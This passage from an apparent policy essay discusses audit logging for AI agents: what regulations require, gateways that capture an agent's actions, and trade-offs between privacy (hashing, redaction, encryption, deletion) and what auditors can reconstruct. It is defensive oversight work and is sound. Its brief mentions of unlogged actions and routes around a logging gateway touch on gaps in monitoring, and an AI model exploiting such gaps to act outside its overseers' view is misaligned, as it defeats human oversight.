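If the document agent were high-risk and its owner followed both the Act and the AIMS minimum, the client's auditor would know that the agent had permission to use the mail service and that it asked to send an email at 16:12. The log wouldn't necessarily show the recipient, the text or the file that the cost estimates came from. If the harness had failed to log a second email, neither text would have required the firm to have a record of it.

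*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes adding the arguments to the AIMS minimum fields, which would take little work. It also calls for a second writer, which takes more work because somebody has to run the gateway and close the routes around it, so it makes sense to use the second writer first for actions that are hard to undo.

None of the texts compared here requires agents to tag their steps by function, though a few individual drafts come close. The Agent Audit Trail draft labels the kind of event. The Intent Declaration Primitive requires an agent to declare its grounds for acting, but the agent can declare "inference" both when it opens a file to explore and when it opens one to check a figure. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) adds a package of session records that a firm could use to show a regulator that its agent followed the declaration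 rules. The auditing architecture links an action to the event that prompted it, which partly explains why the agent acted but doesn't classify the step.

This omission is less serious than the missing arguments. A rule that made agents tag their steps would produce many unchecked labels. A standard format for the tags firms already use would be more helpful, and the two forthcoming logging standards could still include one.

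### Privacy, secrets and storage

Filling these gaps means recording more, and much of the extra material concerns people. Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that audit records reveal what users wanted and what data the agent handled for them. The document agent's log would also show when the employee works, which clients they deal with and how often they have to redo a summary. If they asked the agent to help with a letter about sick leave, the log would contain that too. A manager could use a record intended for checking the agent to monitor the employee.

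Logs can also contain secrets, such as access tokens, that a reader could copy and use for a new transaction with different details, such as a larger payment. The IETF draft therefore recommends logging a token's identifier or hash rather than the whole token. An auditor loses almost nothing, because the identifier is enough to find the matching grant.

Storage costs depend mostly on whether the firm keeps the content as well as the log. If the firm runs the document agent 1,000 times a day, with eight tool calls per run and one kilobyte per log entry, the log grows by 8 megabytes a day, or about 1.5 gigabytes over six months. Keeping 2 megabytes of files and text from each run would add about 366 gigabytes. These sizes are assumptions, but most firms could afford to store even the larger amount. Having a second copy of every client's documents is probably the bigger worry.

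The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people whose data appears in a log the right to have it deleted in certain circumstances, for example when a firm no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The right doesn't cover data that the firm must keep by law or needs for legal claims. Once the AI Act's logging duties apply, the owner of a high-risk agent can cite the six-month minimum for keeping logs. No such duty covers the document agent, so its owner would need another justification for keeping the same information.

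Deletion also conflicts with tamper protection. If the firm removes an entry from a simple hash chain, the chain fails verification. The firm can instead store the content separately and put only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the content without breaking the chain, and an auditor can still see that an entry existed.

### What hashing, redaction and restricted access remove

Each way of protecting people in the log also limits what an auditor can do with it.

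| Measure | What an auditor can still do | What a later review loses |
|---|---|---|
| Store a hash instead of the value | Compare it with a value they already have | The value itself |
| Redact text before storing it | Read whatever remains | The removed text, permanently |
| Encrypt the record for a particular auditor | Read everything, with the key | Everything, if the key is lost |
| Use a different run identifier for each service | Follow actions within one service | The links between services, unless someone kept them |

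Suppose the firm stores only a hash of each recipient's address and has an approved list of 40 addresses. The auditor can hash all 40 and look for matches. If a logged hash matches none of them, the auditor knows the email broke the policy but can't tell who received it, so can't ask them to delete it. The hash also doesn't show whether the address was inside or outside the firm. Logging the domain name separately, such as "example.net", would show this and reveal less than the full address.

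Hashing doesn't always hide a value. If clients have six-digit numbers, an ordinary computer can hash all million possibilities within seconds and find the match. The firm can prevent this by combining each number with a long random value, stored elsewhere, before hashing it. An auditor then needs the random value to check a number against its hash. If the firm deletes the random value, outsiders can no longer guess the number, but the auditor can't check it either.

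Redaction works best when the firm knows in advance which details no auditor will want. A filter that removed all sums of money from stored emails would have protected commercial information, but it would also have removed the cost estimates that the client complained about. Passwords are safer to redact, since an auditor rarely needs the password itself. The log should also record each removal and the rule that required it, because an unexplained blank looks like a field the agent left empty.

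Restricting access keeps the most evidence. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting sensitive content so that only a particular auditor can read it. Employees' managers then can't browse the records, but the auditor can still see the whole email. The content still exists, though, so an attacker could steal it or a court could order the firm to produce it. The firm should also record who opens the content and why in a separate, much smaller log.

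None of these measures hides everything. Even a transparency log that receives only hashes reveals when an interaction took place. An identifier that follows a run from one company to another can also show roughly how large the job was, who took part and how they divided the work. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose replacing the list of earlier participants with an opaque code when a run leaves the firm, and keeping the key inside the firm. The client's auditor would then need the firm's help to trace the cost estimates back to the helper agent, which is a problem if the firm itself is under suspicion.

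A sensible compromise for the document agent would be to keep short entries (the recipient, the attachment's hash and the grant) for a few years, and the full text under restricted access for perhaps six months. If someone complains during that time, the firm should suspend deletion for the runs in question.

For a grant, the firm should instead count the retention period from the last action that relied on it. If an employee approved a batch in January and the agent relied on that approval to send an email in November, deleting January's grants in July would leave no record of the permission for that email.
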